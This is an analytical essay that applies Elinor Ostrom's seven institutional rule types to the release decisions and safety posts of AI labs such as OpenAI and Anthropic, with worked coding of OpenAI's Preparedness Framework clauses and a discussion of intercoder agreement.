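# Applying institutional rule typologies to the internal safety governance of AI labs

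## Ostrom's rule types and how AI labs decide on releases

An institutional rule typology sorts the rules behind a group decision by the part of the decision each rule changes. *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (Ostrom, 2005) distinguishes seven types: position, boundary, choice, aggregation, information, payoff and scope rules. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist known for her work on how communities run fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, meant them for any setting in which people's choices jointly produce a result. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, are one such setting. When a lab has a new model, its testers, safety committees, executives and directors may all help decide whether outsiders get it, when, and on what conditions. Policies, charters and laws set out some of what each of them may do, and much of the rest is a matter of habit.

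Discussions of lab governance often use broad labels such as "independent oversight" or "a safety veto", each of which covers several rules. A committee with a veto needs seats, a way to fill them, the power to block, a voting method and access to information. If any of these is missing, the veto may be ineffective. Ostrom similarly criticized the advice to "create private property" because it doesn't specify which rules to change.

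The typology is part of the larger Institutional Analysis and Development framework, an early version of which Larry Kiser and Ostrom published in 1982. The framework lists elements to look for and the relations among them, but it yields no predictions until someone adds a theory of how people behave.

### The action situation

The unit of analysis is the action situation, a setting in which people holding particular positions choose actions that jointly produce an outcome. Examples include buyers and sellers trading in a market and legislators voting on a bill. Ostrom describes every action situation using the same seven parts: the participants, their positions, the actions open to each position, the possible outcomes, the control each participant has over the outcome, the information they have, and the costs and benefits that follow. Each of the seven rule types acts directly on one of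 these parts.

In Ostrom's vocabulary, a rule is a shared and enforced understanding among participants about what they must, must not or may do or bring about. A shared understanding without enforcement is a norm, and one person's private plan is a strategy. Outcomes depend on the character of the community and on physical facts as well as on rules, since no rule can, for example, make a canal carry more water than the river supplies.

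### The seven types on one canal

Take an invented but ordinary case. Forty farming households draw water from one canal, and an irrigation committee runs it.

A position rule creates a role. The canal has three roles: member, committee member and water guard. The position rule may also fix how many people hold each role, but it doesn't give the guard any powers. Not every canal needs a guard. Ostrom reports a study by Shui Yan Tang of 28 farmer-run irrigation systems. Eleven had no guard, and in five of those the farmers watched one another closely enough to keep rule-breaking low.

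Boundary rules determine who may enter a role, how they are chosen, and how they leave or lose it. Only households with land below the headgate may become members. The members elect the committee for two years, and the committee hires the guard and can dismiss him. The content of such rules seems to matter. In Tang's wider sample of 43 systems, fewer than 40 percent of those that required only land ownership rated well on maintenance and rule-following, compared with more than 90 percent of those with other or additional requirements.

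A choice rule states what the holder of a role must, may or must not do. A household may open its gate only in its weekly time slot, and the guard must close any gate left open at any other time. Polski and Ostrom call these "authority rules" in *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*, a name also used elsewhere in the literature.

Aggregation rules determine whose agreement is needed and how separate judgments become one decision. Three of the five committee members can change the rotation of time slots, but lending water to the next village takes all five. A complete aggregation rule also has a fallback for when the required agreement isn't reached. On this canal, the old rotation stands. Ostrom cites laboratory experiments on allocating airport landing slots in which every participant had to agree. The experimenters tried three fallbacks: keeping the existing allocation,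 drawing at random, and taking slots from the largest holders to give to those with few or none. The results depended strongly on which fallback applied.

An information rule specifies what information must be shared, with whom, when and in what form. For example, the guard must record every gate opening in a book and read the entries aloud at a monthly meeting. A rule requiring secrecy would also be an information rule.

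Payoff rules attach rewards or penalties to actions or outcomes. A household that takes water out of turn pays a small fine the first time and a larger one the next. The guard earns a share of each harvest, as some guards do in South India. Seven of Tang's 43 systems had no deliberate punishment for rule-breaking, and all seven performed poorly.

A scope rule specifies which outcomes are allowed or required. For example, one such rule requires that enough water stay in the river below the headgate for the next village during the dry months. The committee can choose how to meet this requirement, whereas a ban on opening gates at night is a choice rule because it specifies an action. The water requirement also has a limited reach, since it applies only in the dry months.

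In practice, a rule affects more than one part of a situation. A city that limits the number of taxi licences has adopted a boundary rule, but the limit also raises drivers' earnings and passengers' waiting times. Ostrom and Sue Crawford, her co-author on the chapter that sets out the typology, therefore classify a rule by the part it changes directly. A rule that fits none of the five types other than choice and scope counts as a choice rule if it is about an action and a scope rule if it is about an outcome.

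### What holds when a rule is missing

If no rule of a given type exists, the situation still has a structure. Ostrom and Crawford call what then holds the default condition.

| Missing rule | Default condition | On the canal |
|---|---|---|
| Position | There is one position | Everyone is simply a water user |
| Boundary | Anyone can hold it | A newcomer can start drawing water |
| Choice | Each person can take any physically possible action | Households open their gates at will |
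| Aggregation | People act independently, and physical relationships combine their actions into an outcome | Households upstream get water first |
| Information | Each person can communicate anything through any available channel | Nobody has to report an open gate |
| Payoff | Each person keeps what they can obtain and defend | The household that takes extra water keeps the larger harvest |
| Scope | Each person can affect any physically possible state of the world | The canal may drain the river |

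These defaults presume a legal system in which people may do whatever no rule forbids. When all seven are in force at once, they produce Thomas Hobbes's state of nature. Ostrom illustrates this with a game in which one household has ten chickens and another has ten sacks of potatoes. If they swapped five for five, each would hold goods worth 15 instead of 10. But the second household could seize the five chickens on offer and keep its potatoes, leaving it with goods worth 20 and the first household with goods worth 5. The first household foresees this and offers nothing, so both stay at 10.

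Getting the households to trade takes seven new rules of four types. They create the position of judge, set who may trade and how the community selects the judge, permit offers and complaints, oblige the judge to act against theft, and require both parties to agree to an exchange. A household that snatches now ends up with nothing, so it trades. This result depends largely on the judge's obligation to act. If the judge *may* punish theft rather than *must*, the judge's brother has reason to steal, because he might go unpunished.

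The lists of defaults have changed over time. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, reproduces one from 1994 in which each player can know the consequences of everyone's actions if there is no information rule. Under the 2005 default, people are only free to talk. This suits a lab better, because a tester who discovers a dangerous ability may or may not tell the board, so an analyst cannot presume that the directors know.

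A gap in a lab's safety policy rarely means that no rule applies, because corporate law, employment contracts and the chain of command fill much of it. If the policy doesn't specify who can stop a release, executives decide under their ordinary authority. A confidentiality agreement may also forbid staff to speak, even when the policy doesn't cover reporting. An analyst should check these other sources before recording a default.

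Gaps deserve this attention because they can be more informative than the wording of existing rules. Ostrom found no particular rule that was associated with good performance across all irrigation systems, fisheries and forests, but the absence of any boundary or choice rule was consistently associated with poor performance. This evidence does not automatically apply to companies, but it is a good reason to look for missing rules before comparing the details of written ones.

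### Rules on paper and rules in use

A rule on paper is one written in a policy, charter or law. A rule in use is one that participants follow and expect others to enforce, whether or not anyone has written it down. Ostrom also calls rules in use "working rules" and identifies them as the rules people would refer to if fellow participants asked them to explain and justify their actions.

Ostrom wrote little about how one kind of rule becomes the other. Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, partly fills this gap by describing three relations between formal law and working rules. Sometimes the law is the working rule. A US president must be at least 35, and nobody interprets that to allow a 30-year-old candidate. Sometimes a social norm turns the law into a different but related rule. American drivers commonly go about five miles an hour over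 the posted speed limit, and the police mostly let them. The posted limit still matters because the norm is based on it and a court would uphold a ticket for driving three miles an hour over. Sometimes law and behaviour have no evident connection. In Shasta County, California, the law assigned the cost of fencing against stray cattle, but the legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that ranchers, their neighbours and even local lawyers did not know what it required. Neighbours followed a social norm of sharing the cost.

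Cole treats the three as ranges on a continuum and leaves open how common each is. He also accepts that there is no objective point at which weak enforcement turns a rule into a recommendation.

His subject is law, whereas a lab can usually revise its own policy, and often no court will enforce it. His typology still supplies three hypotheses to test on any clause: staff follow it as written, follow an adjusted version, or ignore it. These are hard to tell apart. If a committee has never used its power to block a release, that power may have no force in practice, or people may shape their proposals in advance so that the committee has nothing to block, and the written policy would be the same in both cases.

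Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, adds that participants often do not think of their rules in use as rules, so a researcher has to spend time on site and learn which questions to ask. Outsiders can seldom do this in an AI lab, so they have to rely mostly on episodes in which somebody visibly applied, bent or broke a rule.

### Three levels of rules

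Rules also govern how other rules are made. At the operational level, people take day-to-day actions, such as a household opening its gate. At the collective-choice level, they change the rules for these actions, as when the committee alters the rotation. At the constitutional level, they decide who takes part in making rules and how, such as whether votes are allocated by household or by hectare. All seven rule types appear at each level.

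Polski and Ostrom use American banks to show why this matters. For a long time, a bank could not decide for itself to open branches in another state. It could study the idea and hire lobbyists, but legislatures made the decision, and federal law deferred to the states. The US Constitution let Congress impose a rule on the states within limits, and Congress did so in 1994. Anyone who studied only the banks' own decisions would have missed the source of the constraint.

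A lab's release decision is operational, amending its safety policy is collective choice, and the charter or law that determines who may amend the policy is constitutional. Deeper rules are usually slower and harder to change, which is why people can rely on them. They become easier to change when the same people act at more than one level. Ostrom gives the example of a boss who asks an employee, "How about changing the way we do X?" If they agree on a better way, they have moved from acting under rules to making them, perhaps without noticing. Similarly, a lab that amends its policy and then releases a model may have broken no rule, even though the old policy did not constrain the release.

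### The path from training to release

Ostrom treats an organization as a set of linked action situations, in which the outcome of one becomes an input to the next. A lab's process for releasing a model has this structure, though labs differ in the number and order of steps.

Engineers first train the model. Staff, sometimes with outside testers, then run capability tests to find out whether it can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. They compare the results with the lab's safety framework, a published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Each framework describes capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger duties. If the model reaches one, reviewers carry out a safeguard review to judge whether protections such as trained refusals, monitoring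 of users and security against theft are strong enough. An internal safety committee reads the findings and gives advice. One or more executives then decide whether, when and on what conditions to release the model outside the lab. The board of directors, or a committee of it, oversees this release decision and in some labs can reverse it. The lab may release the model in stages, first to a few chosen partners and later to the public.

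In practice the steps overlap. Testers work on early versions while training continues, and staff may use a model inside the lab well before outsiders get it. Decisions on training and internal use are separate action situations, so a rule that applies only at release does not govern them.

### Why information and scope rules belong in the list

A list of five types (position, boundary, choice, aggregation and payoff) leaves out information and scope rules. Ostrom's field research lends the shorter list some support, since she treated information, scope and aggregation rules as additions to the main tools for managing shared resources. The case for leaving out information rules is weaker for AI labs, though. Farmers can see whether an irrigation gate is open, but few people in a lab see first-hand the test results that reveal a model's dangerous abilities, and everyone later in the release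 process decides based on what those few report.

Groundwater is a closer parallel, because producers can't see how much their neighbours pump. Ostrom reports William Blomquist's study of eight basins in southern California. In the basins that had overcome severe overdraft, all producers had to report how much they pumped, officials could verify the figures, and every producer was entitled to an annual report on the others. The one basin still in overdraft did not have the same rules. This is weak evidence that such rules help, since only one basin failed.

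Scope rules belong in the list because safety frameworks cover outcomes as well as actions. A requirement to keep some risk below a stated level doesn't specify an action, so it would fit poorly among choice rules. Scope rules also cover which models and uses the requirement applies to, and a model outside that scope triggers none of the duties, however strict they are. US agency officials discussing scope rules at a workshop Ostrom describes liked the idea of regulating by results, but such rules are hard to apply because regulators find it harder to measure performance than to establish whether someone took a forbidden action.

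## Choosing a decision to study and coding its rules

An institutional analysis of a lab starts from one decision and works outwards. McGinnis, in *The IAD Framework in Action*, lays out ten steps for this kind of work, based on notes for graduate students. The steps hardly touch on how to read a policy document, so an analyst also needs a coding manual. For a release decision, the combined procedure looks like this:

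1. Pick one decision with a date, and write down two or three rival explanations of its outcome.
2. List the decisions that fed into it and the ones that followed from it.
3. Gather the documents in force on that date.
4. Split them into single rules.
5. Code each rule by type.
6. Mark whether evidence of practice confirms it.

Coding often turns up a decision that the first list missed, in which case the analyst goes back to step 2.

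### Picking the decision

"Should OpenAI release its model o1, and on what conditions?" is a narrow enough question to study, because the decision had a date, identifiable participants and alternatives they could have chosen. Almost any rule in the company could bear on "Does OpenAI govern itself well?", which makes that question too broad.

The date of a decision determines which rules to code. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. It released o1 between the two, so the first version applies to that release. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) analyses the second version but cites the release of o1 to support one of its findings. The release may illustrate the company's habits, but it can't show the second version's effects.

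The analyst starts by listing rival explanations, because they limit how many linked decisions need studying. Suppose a lab releases a model three months late. Its safety committee may have found the safeguards too weak, the lab may have lacked the computing capacity to serve customers, or managers may have been waiting for a competitor's launch. Each explanation points to different linked decisions: the committee's review, the allocation of chips, or the commercial calendar. McGinnis advises following up only the linked decisions that help distinguish between the explanations. For each one, the analyst asks who had what information, what might have stopped them from using it, and whether the same people write, carry out and enforce the rules.

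Decisions made after the release belong on the list too. The lab may widen access, its board may review what happened, or executives may rewrite the policy. If they rewrite it shortly after the release, the changes can show which clause had been causing problems.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table ranks the usual sources by their value as evidence of a rule on paper.

| Source | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
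|---|---|---|
| Charters, bylaws and official filings | Who holds a formal power, such as electing directors | Whether anyone uses the power |
| Safety frameworks | What the lab committed itself to on a given date | Whether staff kept to it |
| System cards (reports a lab publishes on a model's tests and safeguards) | Which tests and findings the lab reports | What the lab left out, and any dispute before the decision |
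| Sworn testimony | What a named participant will state under penalty of perjury | Whether memory or an interest in the case has coloured the account |
| Press reporting from documents or named sources | Events, dates and who took part | What the sources chose not to share |
| Anonymous accounts | That a claim deserves checking | Whether the claim is true |

Sources rank differently for rules in use. Sworn testimony comes first, particularly when lawyers can confront the witness with emails from the time, and a charter ranks near the bottom. An anonymous account may be the only sign that staff ignore a written rule. It is a reason to look for a second source, and the analyst should treat the point as unconfirmed until one is found.

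System cards need careful reading because labs decide what goes into them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to publishing the scope of its testing and its reasoning for major deployments, but allows it to redact or summarize these disclosures. If a system card doesn't mention a test, someone may still have run it.

Each source is also good evidence only for a certain period. Coggins and colleagues write that OpenAI's chief executive "currently co-leads" the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), citing the 2024 announcement in which the board formed the committee. That announcement shows who led the committee at the start, so a claim about its leadership in 2025 needs a later document.

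### The grammar of a single rule

Policy documents rarely list each rule separately. Under the *Institutional Analysis of Rules-In-Form Coding Guidelines* (Brady, Basurto and colleagues, 2018), coders start with the document's own sections and list items, divide these into sentences, and then split any sentence that contains more than one rule.

Coders identify individual rules using the syntax that Crawford and Ostrom proposed in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). A full rule has five parts: who it applies to, whether they may, must or must not act, the action itself, when or where the rule applies (the condition), and the penalty for a breach (the "or else"). *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis* (Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues, 2010), which first applied the syntax to legislation, gives a traffic example: you (who) must (obligation) stop your car (action) at a red light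 (condition), or the police officer will give you a ticket (or else). If the text states no condition, the coder assumes that the rule always applies. Later manuals add a sixth part, the object, which is the person or thing the action affects.

Without the "or else", the statement is a norm. If it has no "may", "must" or "must not" either, it is a shared strategy, which describes what people in that position do.

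Definitions don't fit this pattern, and Basurto and colleagues discarded them. Doing the same with a lab's policy would lose too much. For example, the second version of OpenAI's framework gives "OpenAI Leadership" all final decisions on deployment, and its definition of that term shows that one person makes them, either the CEO or a person the CEO designates. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) gives definitions their own syntax, with the thing being defined in place of the actor.

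Splitting makes the number of rules depend partly on layout. Basurto and colleagues imagine a sentence that requires a department to carry out four tasks by the end of the year. The sentence counts as one statement when written as running text, but as five when the tasks are listed as items (a) to (d), because the opening line also becomes a statement. A lab whose framework yields more rules than another's therefore does not necessarily have stricter ones.

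### Three clauses from OpenAI's framework

The table applies the grammar to three clauses from the second version of OpenAI's framework. The first concerns models that reach "High" capability, the lower of the framework's two capability thresholds. The other two involve the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal committee that reviews test results and advises the Leadership.

| Part | Safeguards before release | Summaries for staff | Decisions without the SAG |
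|---|---|---|---|
| Who | OpenAI (implied) | Employees | OpenAI Leadership |
| May, must or must not | Must | May | May (the text has "can") |
| Does what | Have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Request and receive a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation | Make decisions without the SAG's participation |
| When | Before deploying a covered system with High capability | At any time, within limits for highly sensitive information | At any time (implied) |
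| Or else | None | None | None |
| Type | Scope | Information | Aggregation |

The subject of the first clause in the original is "covered systems", but a system cannot have duties. Brady and colleagues tell coders to replace an inanimate subject with whoever would have to act. The clause doesn't name an officer or team, so the coder enters "OpenAI" and marks it as implied.

It also has no "or else", so under the strict grammar it is a norm, even though it contains "must". But the penalty may be elsewhere in the document. Frantz and Siddiki treat "or else" as a link from one statement to another, and the links can form a chain. In their example, organic farmers must comply with the regulations, or else certifiers must revoke their certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifiers' accreditation.

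The closest match to such a link in OpenAI's framework is a clause on noncompliance. The company promises to investigate possible breaches of the policy and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" where it substantiates a report. This is a weak "or else" because the clause doesn't specify a penalty or who would impose it, and "corrective action" could mean repairing a safeguard rather than disciplining the person who skipped it. A coder can record it once, as a general consequence for the whole document, but shouldn't enter it against each clause, since that would imply OpenAI had written a specific penalty there.

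Laws, like AI companies' policies, can omit penalties. Basurto and colleagues coded 245 statements in two pieces of US legislation, a federal transportation law and a Georgia abortion bill, and found an explicit "or else" in only four. The transportation law had none, although the planning bodies it governs could lose federal funding if they ignored it. If a lab's policy states no penalty, the penalty may be in another document, as with other gaps in the policy.

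The second clause lets employees "receive" a summary, which implies that somebody must supply it, but it doesn't specify who or how quickly. It is best to code this as two rules, a permission for employees and an implied obligation on the company. An analyst looking for evidence of practice will then know to check both whether employees ask for summaries and whether they receive them.

Verbs can also be ambiguous. Much of the framework describes what "we will" do, which could be a promise (a norm) or a description of the company's plans (a strategy). Treating "will" as "must" is defensible in a document that OpenAI presents as a set of commitments, provided the analyst states the choice and applies it consistently. Basurto and colleagues also gave "should" the same force as "must". Doing that here would hide a difference in OpenAI's text, where a report on safeguards "should" include certain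 information but High-capability systems "must" have the safeguards. Keeping the original verb in a separate column preserves the difference.

### Clauses that fit two types

Brady and colleagues have coders assign each statement a rule type by matching its action to a basic verb: "be" for position rules, "enter or leave" for boundary rules, "do" for choice, "jointly affect" for aggregation, "send or receive" for information, "pay or receive" for payoff and "occur" for scope. Many clauses match more than one verb and are then classified by the part of the action situation they change directly.

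The third clause in the table is an aggregation rule because it directly establishes that a decision doesn't need the SAG's participation. It could be read as a choice rule, since it describes something the Leadership may do, but another clause already gives the Leadership the power to make final decisions. Under the manual by Brady and colleagues, it would not count as an aggregation rule, because the manual reserves that type for actions that two or more actors must carry out together. Ostrom's category is wider and includes arrangements that give some participants more say than others. The wider category works better for a lab, because a rule that lets one person decide alone is as important as one that requires two people to agree.

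The safeguards clause counts as a scope rule here because it sets a result, a sufficiently small risk, and leaves the means to the company. This classification is less clear-cut, since the clause could also be read as a choice rule that bans deploying a system without safeguards. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capability, the higher threshold, until it has specified adequate safeguards. That is a choice rule because halting is an action.

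For cases that the test doesn't resolve, Brady and colleagues use the first type that fits in a fixed order: position, boundary, aggregation, payoff, information. Their example is an applicant who must pay an entry fee. The fee is a cost, which suggests a payoff rule, but it is also a condition of entry, so the clause is coded as a boundary rule. In a study of labs, this order can undercount information rules. If a candidate for a safety committee had to disclose financial interests before joining, the clause would count only as a boundary rule. Recording information as a second type would include it in both counts.

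### Checking one coder against another

Coding depends heavily on judgement, so a second person should code some of the same clauses without seeing the first person's answers. Brady and colleagues recommend doing this for a fifth of the statements. They regard agreement of 85 percent or less as low, though some earlier researchers accepted 80 percent.

Raw agreement flatters the coders, because two people who assigned types at random would sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

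kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders classify 50 clauses and agree on 40, an observed agreement of 0.8. Each finds 15 choice rules, 10 information rules, 10 scope rules, 5 each of position, boundary and aggregation rules, and no payoff rules. The probability that both would label a clause a choice rule by chance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The same calculation gives 0.04 each for information and scope rules and 0.01 for each of the other three types, so chance agreement totals 0.2. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. Chance alone would produce 10 agreements, and the coders achieved 30 of the other 40 possible agreements.

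With the same 40 agreements, kappa would fall to about 0.52 if each coder had labelled 35 clauses as choice rules and 15 as information rules, because chance agreement would be 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Kappa will also tend to be lower when a lab policy consists mostly of one type of rule.

Brady and colleagues doubt that kappa suits this kind of coding and call for more research on which statistic to use. Their doubt probably applies most to coding the parts of the grammar, where coders mark off stretches of text. Kappa was designed for tasks like choosing one of seven rule types from a fixed list.

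Basurto and colleagues report that coders disagreed more about conditions than about actors. On the abortion bill, two coders agreed on 94 percent of the actors and 88 percent of the conditions. On the transportation law, they agreed on 70 percent of the actors and only 45 percent of the conditions. In both cases they agreed perfectly on whether a statement was a rule, a norm or a strategy, but 238 of the 245 statements were norms, so coders who labelled everything a norm would have done almost as well.

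The transportation law was harder to code because it often left the actor unstated and its organizations had overlapping roles. Lab frameworks have the same weakness. The "we" in OpenAI's text may be the chief executive, the SAG or a team of engineers, so coders should agree on a list of actors before they start. After coding, they should check which rule types they disagreed on. If most of the ten disagreements in the example were between choice and scope, the definitions of those two types would need revising.

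### Earlier studies

No published study appears to apply all seven rule types to a lab's release decisions. The closest precedents either use the types in another setting or examine a lab's policy with a different tool.

*From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) examines PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three open-source projects that produce software for building AI models. Its action situation is the process by which outsiders contribute code. The researchers collected 109 documents dating from before 2025, divided them into passages that each set out one arrangement, and grouped the passages into 17 themes spread over all seven rule types. One researcher did the initial coding, a second reviewed it, and a third helped settle persistent disagreements. This is a reasonable way to refine categories, but it doesn't measure agreement between independent coders.

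They also traced the documents' history through 1,754 recorded edits. After discarding changes of wording, format or location that left a rule intact, they had 265 substantive rule changes. Rules on daily work, such as how to submit and review code, generally appeared early and changed often. Many rules on roles and how people obtain them came later and changed less. Labs don't publish a record of every edit, but an analyst can compare successive versions of a safety framework and should likewise discard changes that leave the rules intact.

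The definitions from Qiu and colleagues need adjusting before reuse. Their position rules include a role's authority and responsibilities, whereas Ostrom's only create the role. Under their definition, a clause that lets a safety committee block a release could fall into the same category as one that only establishes the committee.

Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, applied the typology to the oversight of clinical decisions in Britain's National Health Service to see what AI tools might disturb. Going through the types one by one, they found that teams carried out the oversight, so the usual picture of a single "human in the loop" who can intervene is too simple. For instance, each admitted patient has a named consultant who carries responsibility (aggregation), but junior doctors may hesitate to share opinions or even facts with their seniors (information).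 They call their example high-level and drew it mainly from published literature, with no fieldwork of their own, which is a weak basis for claims about rules in use. The example also concerns hospitals that use AI, not the companies that develop it.

Coggins and colleagues examined a suitable document, the second version of OpenAI's framework, but used affordance theory, which concerns what an object makes possible and for whom. They coded whether the text requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action by the Leadership, the SAG or the SSC. They concluded that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks but demands evaluation of none, encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

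The last conclusion fits the clauses on the Leadership's powers, though it omits the board's power to reverse a decision. The second is harder to accept. OpenAI had removed the label "medium" from the framework, explaining that this level had played no operational part in its work. Removing the label leaves such releases permitted but doesn't encourage them. Coding with the grammar would have shown this, because no statement remains to code and the company may go ahead by default.

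### The objection that coding measures only paper

Coggins and colleagues claim that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning, no written policy could demand anything, and the analysis could not distinguish a strict framework from a lax one. They also apply the point inconsistently, since they code the clause on decisions without the SAG as one that "refuses" the SAG any power to block. If a PDF can't bind the chief executive, it can't bind a committee either.

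A sound objection is that even a perfectly reliable coding of a framework may not describe how the company actually operates. Brady and colleagues say they developed their methods for written rules, not unwritten ones.

Written rules still matter, in part because they determine what counts as a breach. The coding shows that OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to release a model without consulting the SAG, though many observers would call that a violation. Anyone objecting to such a release would have to criticize the rule itself or appeal to another clause, such as the one on safeguards.

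Step 6 deals with the rest of the objection. Following Cole, the coder marks each clause as "followed", "adjusted" or "ignored", or as "unknown" if there is no evidence. Each of the first three marks needs a dated episode and a source. For the clause on staff summaries, testimony that an employee asked for a summary and received it would support "followed". The mark would be "adjusted" if managers supplied summaries only after the model was released, and "ignored" if they routinely refused requests.

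If several witnesses testify that nobody releases a model until a certain executive has approved it, that rule belongs in the table even though no document contains it. The grammar can accommodate the rule, since *IG Parser* (2025), software for encoding such statements, allows for spoken and observed rules as well as written ones. But the witnesses' words will seldom fit neatly into the grammar's five parts, so the coder has to reconstruct the rule and should keep the original testimony beside it.

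For most labs, "unknown" is likely to be the most common mark, so an analysis should report how many clauses received it. An analysis that codes 50 written rules but has evidence of practice for only six of them is still mostly a study of documents.

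## Who holds safety posts and how they are appointed or removed

Position and boundary rules are a good place to start when coding a lab's rules, because every other rule applies to somebody in a post. AI labs describe their safety posts fairly freely but publish much less about how people get or lose them.

The table covers the main posts at five labs. The OpenAI entries come from the terms of the company's 2025 restructuring and from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Most of the Anthropic entries come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are based on the labs' own descriptions from 2025. "Not stated" means the lab's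 main governing document does not address the point.

| Post | Who appoints | Who can remove | Term | Independence and other roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: SAG member | CEO or the CEO's designee | Not stated | One year, renewable | Company leaders; no bar on product roles |
| OpenAI: SAG chair | CEO or the CEO's designee | Not stated | Expected to rotate | Same as members |
| OpenAI: SSC member | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Not stated | Directors from outside management |
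| OpenAI: company director | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Not stated | Mostly outsiders, plus the CEO |
| Anthropic: responsible scaling officer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Co-founders have held it alongside other senior jobs |
| Anthropic: LTBT trustee | The trustees | Not stated | One year | No financial stake in Anthropic |
| Anthropic: director elected by the LTBT | LTBT | LTBT | Three years once the founders' share lapses | Outsiders; a majority of board seats |
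| Anthropic: other director | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | Shareholders, under Delaware's default rule | Three years once the founders' share lapses | Includes the CEO and the president |
| Google DeepMind: safety council member | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Executives lead the councils |
| Meta: release reviewer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Senior company leaders |
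| xAI: "risk owner" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Many entries in the removal column are marked "not stated", but somebody can nearly always remove a safety official. Most American employers can dismiss or reassign staff at will, so if the official is an employee, the chief executive or a lower-level manager can probably remove them.

No post in the table clearly has both daily access to a model's test results and an appointer outside management. Outsiders hold the posts on boards and on Anthropic's trust, but they depend on what the company tells them. The posts closest to the test results go to employees, who owe their jobs to executives whose decisions they review, either directly or through the hierarchy.

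### OpenAI's advisory group, board committee and Foundation

OpenAI describes the SAG as a cross-functional group of its own leaders. The chief executive or a designee appoints the SAG's members and chair, and can reject its advice. Members serve one-year terms that can be renewed, which OpenAI presents as a way to keep experience in the group while bringing in fresh views. The chair makes any final decision the SAG needs, so the choice of chair may matter more than all the other appointments together.

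The framework doesn't fix the number of seats, set qualifications or bar people who run products from serving. Including product managers could help, since they know which safeguards are practical, but they would be judging launches that their own teams want. The one-year term also gives little protection. A fixed term makes an official independent when nobody can end it early and the holder doesn't need reappointment, but the framework includes neither condition.

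In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its first head of preparedness, to a different research job inside the company. He had led the team that tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness in December 2025. The framework has no boundary rule for this post either, and refers only to a "safety organization leader" who works with the SAG.

The SSC is further from management. Altman was a member when OpenAI's board formed it in May 2024, but in September 2024 the company announced a committee without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Coggins and colleagues were therefore out of date when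 they described Altman in 2025 as the committee's current co-leader.

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured the company above the committee. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, too few for control by ordinary voting. It controls OpenAI Group through a boundary rule instead, with special shares that let it appoint and remove every director.

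The SSC, which can stop a release, became a committee of the Foundation. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions, two of which concerned board membership. The first was that Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend the company board's meetings as an observer. The second was that within a year the Foundation would have at least one more director who was not on both boards. This second condition addressed a weakness in the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors. At the restructuring, everyone on the two boards except Kolter, including Altman, sat on both, so a Foundation board that dismissed the company's directors would have been dismissing its own members.

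### Anthropic's scaling officer and its trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy creates the post of responsible scaling officer, a staff member who oversees how the company carries out the policy. The 2024 and 2025 versions don't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post until October 2024, when Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer.

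*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) names both men among the seven members of the entity that now holds the founders' controlling share. An ordinary employee who obstructs a launch risks their job, but a chief executive would find it much harder to push out a co-founder with a say over that share. That co-founder also stands to gain a great deal from commercial success. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. These are worth some $20 billion at the public offering price, although each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. A coder should therefore record independence from the chief executive and independence from the business in separate columns.

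Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its Class T share carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes a power that would grow over time to cover a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* ties the increases to dates and to the amount of money raised.

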